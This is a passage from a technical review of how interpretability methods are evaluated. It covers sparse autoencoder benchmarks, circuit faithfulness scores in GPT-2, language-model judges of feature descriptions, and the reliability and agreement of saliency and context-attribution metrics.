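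Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder that reconstructs its input well has also found the right components. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activity made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with 20 directions active on average. When all directions were equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of components active on each input, recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible.

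They then made some directions much more common than others, as in real networks. All four autoencoders explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. The rarest directions appeared about once in 300,000 samples, so missing one adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error. The directions in this test were independent, unlike those in a real network, so the percentages may not carry over. But the test shows that reconstruction scores can be fairly high even when most of the components are wrong.

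### How much behaviour a circuit keeps

One of the most studied circuits is in GPT-2. It handles sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". To test it, researchers run the network on such a sentence and replace the activity of every part outside the circuit. They then compare how strongly the network prefers the right name with and without the replacement:

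Circuit faithfulness = 100% × (score for "Mary" − score for "John", circuit only) / (score for "Mary" − score for "John", full network)

The tester can replace the activity of parts outside the explanation with zeros, with its average over similar sentences that mention three different names, or with its value on one such sentence. Zeros remove everything those parts do, while the other two options remove only what varies between sentences.

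Suppose a part outside the circuit always sends a signal of 2, meaning that a name comes next, while the circuit sends a signal of 2 in favour of Mary. A later part multiplies the two signals, so the full network prefers Mary by 4. If the outside part's signal is replaced with its average, which is also 2, the preference stays at 4 and the circuit scores 100%. If the signal is replaced with zero, the preference falls to 0 and the circuit scores 0%.

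Both results are right, but for different questions. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recommend replacing activations with zeros if a researcher wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and with averages if the researcher takes that decision as given.

They show the same effect in the compiled network, mentioned earlier, that computes the share of characters that are "x". One connection carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input, so copying its value from another input changes nothing, but zeroing it breaks the program. Three algorithms for finding circuits had appeared to miss part of the correct circuit because they searched by copying values from other inputs, while the answer key was based on zeroing connections. When the key and the search used the same method, and two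 of the algorithms were adapted to work on single connections, all three found the correct circuit.

The original test of the GPT-2 circuit replaced activity with averages and gave a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues found that other reasonable choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The score rose when they replaced individual connections instead of the whole output of each part. It fell when they replaced activity at every word position, and it was generally lower when they copied values from one sentence instead of averaging. The version that best matched the original claim about the circuit had a median score well above 100%, so the circuit alone gave the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full network did.

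The result also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the percentages are calculated. Suppose the full network scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one in one sentence and 1 point above it in another, while the circuit scores it 2 points above in both. Averaging these differences first gives 2/2.5 = 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives (50% + 200%)/2 = 125%. The original test used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages with the second. Some sentences gave tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full network scores the two names almost equally. The circuit therefore matches the network on average but not on many individual sentences.

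Miller and colleagues list seven earlier studies that each used a different combination of choices, so scores from different papers are hard to compare.

A circuit's size also matters, since a circuit containing the whole network would always score 100%. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) sets common tasks for comparing methods. Its circuit part measures faithfulness at several circuit sizes and takes the area under the curve. The best results came from methods that give each part of the network an attribution score and methods that optimize a mask over the parts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition on the same benchmark, in which combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects worked particularly well.

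The benchmark makes comparisons fairer by fixing the choices that Miller and colleagues varied, but the fixed choices may not suit every question. A method that searches for the best-scoring mask could also exploit a weakness in the test, as optimised heat maps did.

### A language model as the judge

None of these scores shows what a component means. To find out, testers usually collect excerpts that activated the component and ask a language model to describe what the excerpts have in common, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A second model, the scorer, reads the description and predicts where the component will be active in new excerpts. Using a language model as the scorer makes the test extrinsic.

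Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four versions of the test:

- **Simulation:** the scorer predicts the component's activity at each word. The score is the correlation with the actual activity.
- **Detection:** the scorer decides which excerpts activate the component.
- **Fuzzing:** the scorer sees excerpts with some words marked and decides whether the marked words fit the description.
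- **Purity:** the scorer labels how well each excerpt fits the concept. The score is high if the component is most active on the excerpts that fit.

A high score means that the description predicts when the component is active. Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that such a description may not explain how the component affects the network's output. A low score can mean that the component has no clear meaning or that the first model described it badly.

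Paulo and Belrose avoid this ambiguity by removing the description. In their intruder test, the judge sees five excerpts, four of which activate the component, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. The researchers did the task themselves on 56 components and averaged 65%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores for the same components had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. On a set of 40 components, the two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69.

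A strong language model can therefore probably replace a person on this task, although the only people tested were the researchers who designed it. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, was right only 27% of the time, too rarely to replace a person. Paulo and Belrose also tried a score that needs much less computation, using a small network to check whether the activating excerpts resemble each other. Its correlation with the human scores was only 0.48. They suspect that it gives too little weight to the particular words that activate the component.

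### How the test's settings move the scores

Someone who scores descriptions has to choose a collection of texts, a random sample of excerpts and a model to write the descriptions. Van der Ben and colleagues varied each choice in turn, and also reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning. They measured reliability as:

Reliability = variance between components / (variance between components + variance within components)

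The second variance is how much a component's score changes from one setting to another. A reliability of 1 means every component has the same score under every setting, and a reliability near 0 means a component's score under one setting barely predicts its score under another. The table gives the results for autoencoders trained on two language models, Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
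|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random sample of excerpts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Model writing the descriptions | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the descriptions | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The second row is the most worrying, because a new random sample from the same texts should not change the results. On three of the four scores, the ten best components under one sample overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as chance would predict. An engineer who uses such a score to choose components for further study may be choosing them almost at random. Poor reliability between different collections of texts is easier to explain, since a component that responds to computer code may have little to respond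 to in Wikipedia. But reliability was also poor between two collections of general web text.

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that these choices account for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder. On Pythia-160M, the random sample accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. They therefore warn against trusting comparisons between autoencoders that use only one collection and one sample.

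That warning is too broad for random samples, because an autoencoder's score is an average over many components, which cancels out much of the sampling noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a description test five times on one autoencoder with different random seeds. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Averaging over components doesn't cancel out the effect of the choice of texts. Across four text collections, the average simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, so two papers that used different texts could report different scores for the same autoencoder.

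An average score can also hide low scores on the components that matter most. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured each component's share of the total activity on an input and found that those with the largest shares were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. For example, if 990 components score 0.9 and ten score 0.5, the plain average is 0.896. If those ten account for 30% of the activity, the average weighted by activity is only 0.78.

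### High scores without reading the description

Some description tests reveal the correct answers through how the excerpts are prepared. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues network components. The site had cut each activating excerpt around the word with the strongest activity, so that word was exactly in the middle in 91.3% of them. In excerpts that didn't activate the component, the marks were almost never in the middle.

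A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle word is marked needs neither a description nor a language model. Its accuracy, averaged over activating and non-activating excerpts, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models whose answers the site had stored. Chen had to reconstruct which words the site had marked, and the rule's accuracy falls to 0.880 if the marks on non-activating excerpts are placed at random. But a second rule, which only counts the marks and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

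The rules show what a scorer could have exploited, but Chen found little sign that the language models used the middle-word cue. In the only 16 cases per model where the cue pointed to the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks.

To remove the position cue, Chen cut excerpts at random places and used another model, Jev, to simulate the activity of 49 components. The simulated activity had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activity, compared with 0.478 on the site's excerpts. The two sets of excerpts also differed in length and composition, so the cue may not explain the whole drop. When Chen gave Jev descriptions of the wrong components, the correlation fell to 0.013, so Jev was using the descriptions. The components ranked similarly on both sets of excerpts (rank correlation 0.732).

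Chen therefore recommends reporting every description score beside the best score a rule can reach without the description. This is the same precaution as comparing heat maps with a blob in the centre of the image. It takes almost no extra work, because the rules use only the prepared excerpts and their marks.

### Random autoencoders and untrained networks

If an autoencoder's scores reflect what it has learned, it should score clearly higher than one that couldn't learn properly. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each component is active, and a decoder, which gives each component a direction in the layer's activity. Korznikov and colleagues built three versions with restricted training. The first kept its random decoder directions throughout training, and the second kept its random encoder. The third could change its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity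 of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The third version did almost as well as full training. In one comparison, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for full training, and in another its description score was 0.88, compared with 0.90. It also matched or beat full training on RAVEL, which tests fact editing. For example, RAVEL copies components from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the language model then outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there.

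However, this version is much less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, so training has plenty of room to point the component towards something useful. The stricter versions did clearly worse on several tests. They explained only 58% and 60% of the variance, and the one with fixed decoder directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines match trained autoencoders therefore holds mainly for the loosest baseline.

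Their result for sparse probing is stronger. This test measures how well a single component can separate texts by a known property, such as sentiment or language. The version with fixed decoder directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained version, and the version with a random encoder scored 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50. Among tens of thousands of components, a few will match almost any property by chance.

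In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised a network, much as the weight-randomisation test does for heat maps, and then trained an autoencoder on it as usual. In many settings, the description and reconstruction scores were similar for trained and random networks. A random network's activity still depends on the words it receives, so a component that responds to one word can have an accurate description. A good description score therefore doesn't show that the network learned the concept in training. Heap and colleagues suggest also measuring how abstract the components are, since a random network is unlikely to contain much beyond the words themselves.

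### Cheap scores and practical tasks

SAEBench combines eight tests so that developers can see whether better reconstruction leads to better results on other tests. It includes description scoring, sparse probing, RAVEL and a test of removing biology knowledge from a language model without harming its other abilities. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender when predicting profession, and measures how much switching off a few components corrects it. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether switching off the components for one class harms only the classifier for that class. Several tests are extrinsic because they train small classifiers, but Karvonen and colleagues required each evaluation to finish within one to two hours per autoencoder.

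A study that trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types found that gains on easily computed scores for reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably carry over to other tests. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn components at several levels of detail, did best on five of the eight tests at typical levels of sparsity, but a developer who looked only at reconstruction and sparsity would have rejected them because they scored slightly worse than others on those measures.

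Chanin's audit weakens this result because it found problems with two of the five tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. When the tests switched off 500 components, scores on both fell during training, which would imply that training made the autoencoders worse. Chanin also built artificial activity from known directions and compared 35 autoencoders with an ideal one that used the true directions. With ten components switched off, spurious correlation removal ranked the ideal autoencoder below 11 of the 35. Scores on targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with how well the autoencoders recovered the directions. Sparse probing did better, with correlations of 0.70 for one component and 0.76 for four.

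The most reliable test in the audit was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. But few tests could distinguish similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder three times each, and only seven of 34 measures showed differences between variants that were clearly larger than the random differences between training runs. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction measures, which take little compute, are therefore the most precise available, but their precision is of little use if they measure the wrong property.

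Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, try to replace the language-model judge with a calculation. They use 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories about the same subject and record each component's average activity on both stories. The first part of their score takes the component whose activity differs most between the stories:

Contrast = largest value of |*V*₁ − *V*₂|, after rescaling

Here *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the lists of average activities. A second part measures how much the activity on a subject differs from the average over all subjects. Gulko and colleagues add the two parts and subtract 0.25 times the number of active components, on a suitable scale.

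CE-Bench's scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's description scores across 48 autoencoders. Without the penalty for active components, the correlation was 0.55, so a good part of the agreement comes from a simple count of those components, which developers already have. Gulko and colleagues also chose the weight of 0.25 to maximise agreement on the same autoencoders, so 0.71 is probably too high. GPT-4.1 wrote the stories, but developers can reuse them without running a language-model judge each time, so CE-Bench could replace description scores with less computation. However, the doubts about description scores also apply to CE-Bench, and Gulko and colleagues did not compare it with practical tasks.

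The second part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark comes closer to testing whether components are useful for explaining a network. A method has to find where the network stores a quantity used in a task. The tester then changes the activity there and checks whether the network's behaviour changes as it should. Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search, which is trained to find the chosen quantity, did best. Autoencoder components did no better than the layer's original activation values.

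The first comparison is somewhat unfair to autoencoders, because they are trained without information about which quantity to find. But the original numbers have the same disadvantage, and the main reason for training an autoencoder is that its components should be better units of explanation than those numbers, which they were not on these tasks. In the later competition, methods that used more flexible, non-linear transformations improved on the earlier results. Such a transformation might do part of the task's calculation itself, so these methods need a check that the quantity they find is one the network actually uses.

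## How well the tests agree with one another

An easy test can replace a more demanding one only if both rank explanation methods in roughly the same order. Even tests meant to measure the same property often produce quite different rankings. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) scored three methods on a digit classifier with two faithfulness metrics. Plain gradients ranked first on one metric and last on the other.

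Psychologists have a similar problem, because they can't check an anxiety questionnaire by observing anxiety directly. They therefore distinguish between validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and reliability, which is whether it gives consistent results. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. An unreliable test can't be valid, so researchers can fault a metric for inconsistent results without knowing the correct explanation.

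### Whether a metric gives the same ranking on every image

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, treated each image as a judge that ranks the explanation methods. To measure how well the judges agree, they used Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

α is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

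They tested four methods on all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, using one network with 86% accuracy. The methods were gradient size, Gradient ⊙ Input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the pixels. Two of the three metrics delete pixels one after another, one from the top of the ranking and the other from the bottom, and average the fall in the output. The third changes one pixel at a time and correlates the pixels' scores with the changes in output. The table gives α for two ways of filling the deleted pixels.

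| Metric | Average colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion from the top, 20 pixels | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Deletion from the top, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Deletion from the bottom, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Adding an edge detector to the comparison raised the highest value to 0.48, because its rank was fairly consistent across images. A researcher can therefore make a metric look more reliable by including an obviously different method.

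Average scores can still be useful when α is low. With 10,000 images, the averages were very precise, so a developer who fixes the test's settings can tell which method scores best across the dataset. But a doctor with a single scan can't assume that the same method is best for that scan. Some of the disagreement may also arise because different methods are more faithful on different images.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, found much better agreement with a different kind of test. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, such as two tabby cats and two sports cars, and made a heat map for "tabby". Precision is the share of positive attribution that falls on the cats. This test is intrinsic because it needs only the class labels.

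Some methods also give negative scores, which allows further metrics. One is sensitivity, the share of the attribution on the cats that is positive rather than negative. These are the values of α for precision with eight methods and for sensitivity with four:

| Mosaic | Precision, ResNet50 | Precision, VGG11 | Sensitivity, ResNet50 | Sensitivity, VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
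| Random ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Two similar mountain dogs | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

The low precision values for the dogs are unsurprising. If the network can hardly tell the two breeds apart, evidence for one breed will appear in pictures of both, so precision can't measure much.

Fresz and colleagues count the higher reliability of sensitivity as an advantage, but the results on the dogs cast doubt on this. A method that produces almost no negative scores, as one of the four (B-cos) does, has a sensitivity close to 1 on every mosaic, wherever it puts its positive scores. The reliability of 0.98 may therefore reflect only a stable balance of positive and negative scores within each method, which would not make sensitivity a valid measure of faithfulness.

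Fresz and colleagues point out that precision can be misleading too, because a single-pixel explanation could get a perfect score. The ranking of methods also depends on the network. LIME had the best average precision on ResNet50 but the fifth best on VGG11.

### Whether two metrics agree with each other

In the experiment by Tomsett and colleagues, the two deletion tests ranked the methods in opposite orders. Gradient ⊙ Input and SHAP did best when the tester deleted the highest-ranked features first. When the tester deleted the lowest-ranked features first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and Gradient ⊙ Input came last.

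Tomsett and colleagues give two likely causes. First, maps that resemble edges rank large areas of even colour lowest, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information. Second, Gradient ⊙ Input and SHAP give negative scores, so deletion from the bottom begins with pixels that count against the label. The network was over 99% confident on 59% of the images, which left little room for its confidence to rise. On the 1,600 images where confidence was 80% or less, both methods did better than random deletion.

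Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the metrics' scores across images, separately for each method. The single-pixel metric correlated only weakly with deletion from the top (0.00 to 0.34). Correlations between the two deletion tests ranged from 0.11 to 0.77, but a high score is good on deletion from the top and bad on deletion from the bottom. If they used the raw scores, as their description suggests, the 0.77 for SHAP is a disagreement, because SHAP tended to do badly on one test where it did well on the other. This could happen because the network's output falls quickly on some images whichever pixels the tester removes.

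Even deletion from the top gave somewhat different results when the filling changed from the average colour to random colours. The correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.57 to 0.77, which fits the earlier evidence that baseline values can change a ranking. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested a single network, so their results show that metrics can be unreliable but don't establish how unreliable they usually are.

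### Disturbing a metric on purpose

Hedström and colleagues designed *MetaQuantus* to test a metric by disturbing what goes into it. The tester adds noise to the images or to the network's weights, makes new heat maps and scores them again. A harmless disturbance is too small to change the predicted label, and a destructive one changes it. A good metric should barely react to harmless disturbances and should react strongly to destructive ones. MetaQuantus averages four numbers, each between 0 and 1:

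- **Stable scores:** the *p*-value from a statistical test that compares the scores before and after a harmless disturbance. A high value means no detectable change.
- **Stable ranks:** the share of the methods' ranks that stay the same after a harmless disturbance.
- **Changed scores:** 1 minus the *p*-value after a destructive disturbance.
- **Worse scores:** the share of scores that get worse after a destructive disturbance.

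The experiment tested ten metrics on ImageNet with three explanation methods. The table shows results for five of the metrics, averaged over noise in the images and noise in the weights. The first two rows follow from the definitions, not the experiment, and show what two useless metrics would get.

| Metric | Overall | Stable ranks | Worse scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
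| The same number every time | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Pixel-Flipping (a deletion test) | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Pointing game | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Max-Sensitivity (a stability check) | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Weight randomisation | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

Faithfulness Correlation hides random sets of pixels and correlates their total attribution with the change in output. Its scores here are almost indistinguishable from random numbers. The pointing game's scores are closer to constant. Hedström and colleagues suggest that almost any heat map can score well when the box around the object is large, and found that the scores changed more on images with smaller boxes. The pointing game also gives only a yes-or-no score, so it can get worse only on images where the map originally hit the box.

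The overall score is hard to interpret from its range alone. When only chance separates two sets of scores, the *p*-value averages about 0.5. A metric whose scores vary slightly at random would therefore get about 0.88 even if it were perfect on the other three parts.

A more serious problem is the assumption that destructive disturbances should lower the score. Gradient ⊙ Input gives the exact contributions in any linear model, so its explanations stay correct when random numbers replace the weights. A valid metric of faithfulness should give it the top score before and after the replacement, but MetaQuantus would penalise the metric because its score didn't change. Hedström and colleagues themselves warn that reliability doesn't establish validity.

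### Comparing an explanation with its inverse

A deletion or insertion score is hard to interpret on its own, because nobody knows what other heat maps would have scored on the same image. Testers often subtract the score of a random heat map, but a single random map may be unusually good or bad. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, propose subtracting the score of the inverse explanation instead:

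Quality gap = score of the explanation − score of its inverse

The inverse keeps the same values but reverses the ranking of the features. If four features have scores of 0.1, −0.1, 9 and 4, the inverse gives them 4, 9, −0.1 and 0.1. A gap near zero means the explanation is about average, because reversing its ranking makes little difference.

To check this, they used two datasets small enough to score every possible order of the features (362,880 orders for nine features and 3,628,800 for ten). On the larger set, the quality gap kept 85% of pairs of explanations in the order given by the original Pixel-Flipping score. Subtracting the average score of random explanations did as well only when more than six random explanations were used. The quality gap needs one extra scoring, so it doubles the computation instead of multiplying it by seven or more.

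The advantage over a single random explanation was larger for several other metrics, including some based on overlap with the object. It nearly disappeared for single pixels on ImageNet and for Faithfulness Correlation, whose scores vary too much between runs.

Eiras-Franco and colleagues also applied MetaQuantus. With one of two networks, using the inverse explanation instead of a random one raised the reliability of Pixel-Flipping from 0.579 to 0.801. The reliability of two metrics based on overlap with the object stayed at about 0.60 and 0.59.

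The quality gap improves Pixel-Flipping, but it is equivalent to a score that many researchers already report, insertion minus deletion. This version of Pixel-Flipping keeps the top-ranked features and hides the rest, as insertion does. Applied to the inverse, it keeps the bottom-ranked features, which produces the same masked inputs as deletion. The quality gap therefore differs from insertion minus deletion only by a constant that is the same for every heat map of an image. Picard and colleagues found that insertion minus deletion depends on the baseline value as much as either score alone does. A metric can thus withstand the disturbances in MetaQuantus and still change its ranking when the tester switches the baseline from grey to blur.

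### Automatic scores and human decisions

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, compared automatic scores with how well people performed. They asked 320 non-experts to accept or reject labels that a ResNet-34 had given to photographs. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence. Some groups also saw either a heat map or the three most similar training images with that label, and the rest saw nothing more.

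The automatic scores were the pointing game, intersection over union (IoU), and a version of IoU that counts a map as correct if the overlap exceeds 0.5. Their correlations with people's accuracy were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog breeds and for a masking method called Extremal Perturbation on both datasets.

These results are good evidence that the placement of a heat map says little about how people will respond to it, but three features of the design limit what follows:

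- About two people judged each image with each explanation, so an image's accuracy was usually 0, 50 or 100%. Such noisy values would lower the correlation with any score.
- Nguyen and colleagues calculated the correlations only on images that the network had labelled correctly, where the right decision was always to accept. The results can't show whether better-placed maps help people reject wrong labels.
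- All three scores need boxes drawn by annotators. The comparison is therefore between cheap and costly extrinsic tests and doesn't show whether deletion or insertion predicts human performance.

Heat maps also barely improved people's accuracy, so there was little benefit for the scores to predict. On a set of ImageNet images split equally between those the network classified correctly, those it misclassified and those deliberately manipulated, people who saw only the network's confidence were 72.4% accurate. Those with Grad-CAM reached 72.6%, and those with maps from a program that finds eye-catching objects without using the network reached 72.1%. The similar training images helped more, at 76.1%. When Nguyen and colleagues weighted the unmanipulated images by how common each kind is, heat maps added roughly two to four percentage points, but the maps made without the network also helped.

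Colin and colleagues compared a deletion score with human performance across methods, while Nguyen and colleagues compared scores across images within one method. A metric could do well on one comparison and badly on the other, for example by predicting which method helps most on average but not which images it helps with. A developer choosing a method needs the first prediction, and a user deciding whether to trust a particular heat map needs the second.

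### Metrics that resemble the methods they judge

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, found a similar conflict in tests of context attribution, which scores each passage in a language model's prompt by how much it contributed to the answer. Two common metrics use the probability of the original answer. The probability drop is how far the answer's log-probability falls when the top-ranked passage is removed. The LDS, introduced in the section on training examples, here checks whether the attributions predict the effect of removing random sets of passages.

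Trinh and colleagues propose a metric based on whether the answer is correct. Let *A* be the model's accuracy with the passages named in brackets:

Utility = [*A*(top passages only) − *A*(none)] / [*A*(all) − *A*(none)]

Removal impact = [*A*(all) − *A*(all except the top)] / [*A*(all) − *A*(none)]

Task score = √(utility × removal impact)

Suppose accuracy is 40% with no passages, 80% with all of them, 70% with only the top passage and 60% with all but the top passage. The utility is then 0.75, the removal impact is 0.5 and the task score is 0.61.

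The table shows the results for four methods on the language model Qwen3-8B, with ranks in brackets. The task score uses only the top passage.

| Method | Probability drop | LDS | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriBoT | 99.8 (1) | 0.94 (2) | 0.41 (2) |
| ContextCite | 61.7 (2) | 0.96 (1) | 0.33 (3) |
| TracLLM | 50.2 (3) | 0.76 (3) | 0.62 (1) |
| TokenShapley | 49.8 (4) | 0.56 (4) | 0.30 (4) |

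The rank correlation between the probability drop and the LDS is 1 − 6 × 2/(4 × 15) = 0.8, because their squared differences in rank add up to 2. The correlation between the LDS and the task score is only 1 − 6 × 8/(4 × 15) = 0.2, because their squared differences add up to 8.

With only four methods, these numbers are weak evidence. Four of the 24 possible orders would give a correlation of at least 0.8, so a correlation that high would occur by chance one time in six. The agreement between the two probability-based metrics also depends on their settings. If the tester removes the top three passages instead of one, ContextCite falls from second place to last on the probability drop, and the correlation with the LDS becomes −0.2.

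Trinh and colleagues argue that the probability-based metrics favour methods that work in the same way as the metrics. ContextCite removes random sets of passages and fits a linear model to the results, which is almost what the LDS measures. It had the highest LDS in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. AttriBoT estimates the effect of removing one passage at a time, much as the probability drop does. It came first on that metric in all six combinations with Qwen models, while ContextCite came first in the three with the Llama model.

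This resemblance may be fair. If a user wants to know what would happen without a passage, a method that estimates exactly that should score best. But that score doesn't show that the method is good at anything else, such as finding the passages that support a correct answer.

The two goals conflict when the model learned a passage's content in training. Suppose a passage correctly states that a command works in an older version of a programming library, and the model had already learned this. Removing the passage changes nothing, so its score is close to zero. Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure because the passage supports the answer. But the low score may be right if faithfulness means describing what the model computes.

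The same question applies to their second measure. They trained a copy of each model further on some of the source documents and compared the rankings of passages before and after. The overlap was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. They treat the change as a flaw in the methods, but a model that has learned a fact may rely less on the passage that states it, in which case a faithful ranking should change.

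Combining this overlap with the task score gives an extrinsic metric, because computing it requires the newly trained copy. On Qwen3-8B with the top three passages, this metric has a correlation of −0.4 with the probability drop. Part of the disagreement could come from the data, since the probability-based results come from general questions and the others from cybersecurity questions.

### A faulty metric or a different property

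When two metrics disagree, one may be faulty, or they may measure different properties. For example, insertion and deletion should disagree about a map that marks only one dog in the photograph with two dogs, because they measure different properties, and a tester should report both scores. But when random scores beat real methods on the uncorrected sufficiency test for language models, the test was faulty.

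One is to repeat each metric with everything else unchanged. A noisy metric can't correlate strongly with anything, as a standard formula from psychological testing shows:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of metric A × reliability of metric B)

If two metrics each have a reliability of 0.3, they will correlate at only 0.3 even if they measure exactly the same property. Tomsett and colleagues considered repetition irrelevant because their explanation methods and network always give the same results. But their single-pixel metric used a random sample of 100 pixels, and one of their ways of replacing pixels used random colours. Repeating those tests with new random samples would show how much of the disagreement was noise. Sampling noise also affects description scores for autoencoder components.

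Networks whose correct explanation is known provide another kind of evidence. For the network that reads *x*₁ and ignores its copy *x*₂, a faithfulness metric is wrong if it scores a map marking *x*₂ higher than one marking *x*₁. Such networks could also show which of the conflicting retraining tests to trust as a measure of faithfulness. Tomsett and colleagues tried to create known explanations with images from visual reasoning tests, but they had to use very simple networks, and the results did not match those on more complex ones. The test networks therefore have to resemble the networks that people want to explain.

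If two metrics measure different properties, a researcher should also be able to predict where they will disagree. Trinh and colleagues' account implies that probability-based and task-based scores should agree on questions the model can't answer without the passages, and disagree on questions it can. Testing this requires both scores on the same questions. If the scores disagreed equally on both kinds of question, prior knowledge would not explain the disagreement.

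Explanations that ignore the network provide another check on a metric. The edge detector's success on deletion from the bottom is suspicious but not conclusive, because the network may rely on edges. A researcher could repeat the test on a network trained to classify images by their average colour. If the edge detector still scored best, its score would reflect something other than faithfulness.

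Agreement between two metrics needs the same checks, because both can have the same fault. For example, ROAD and ROAR both give better scores to smooth heat maps.
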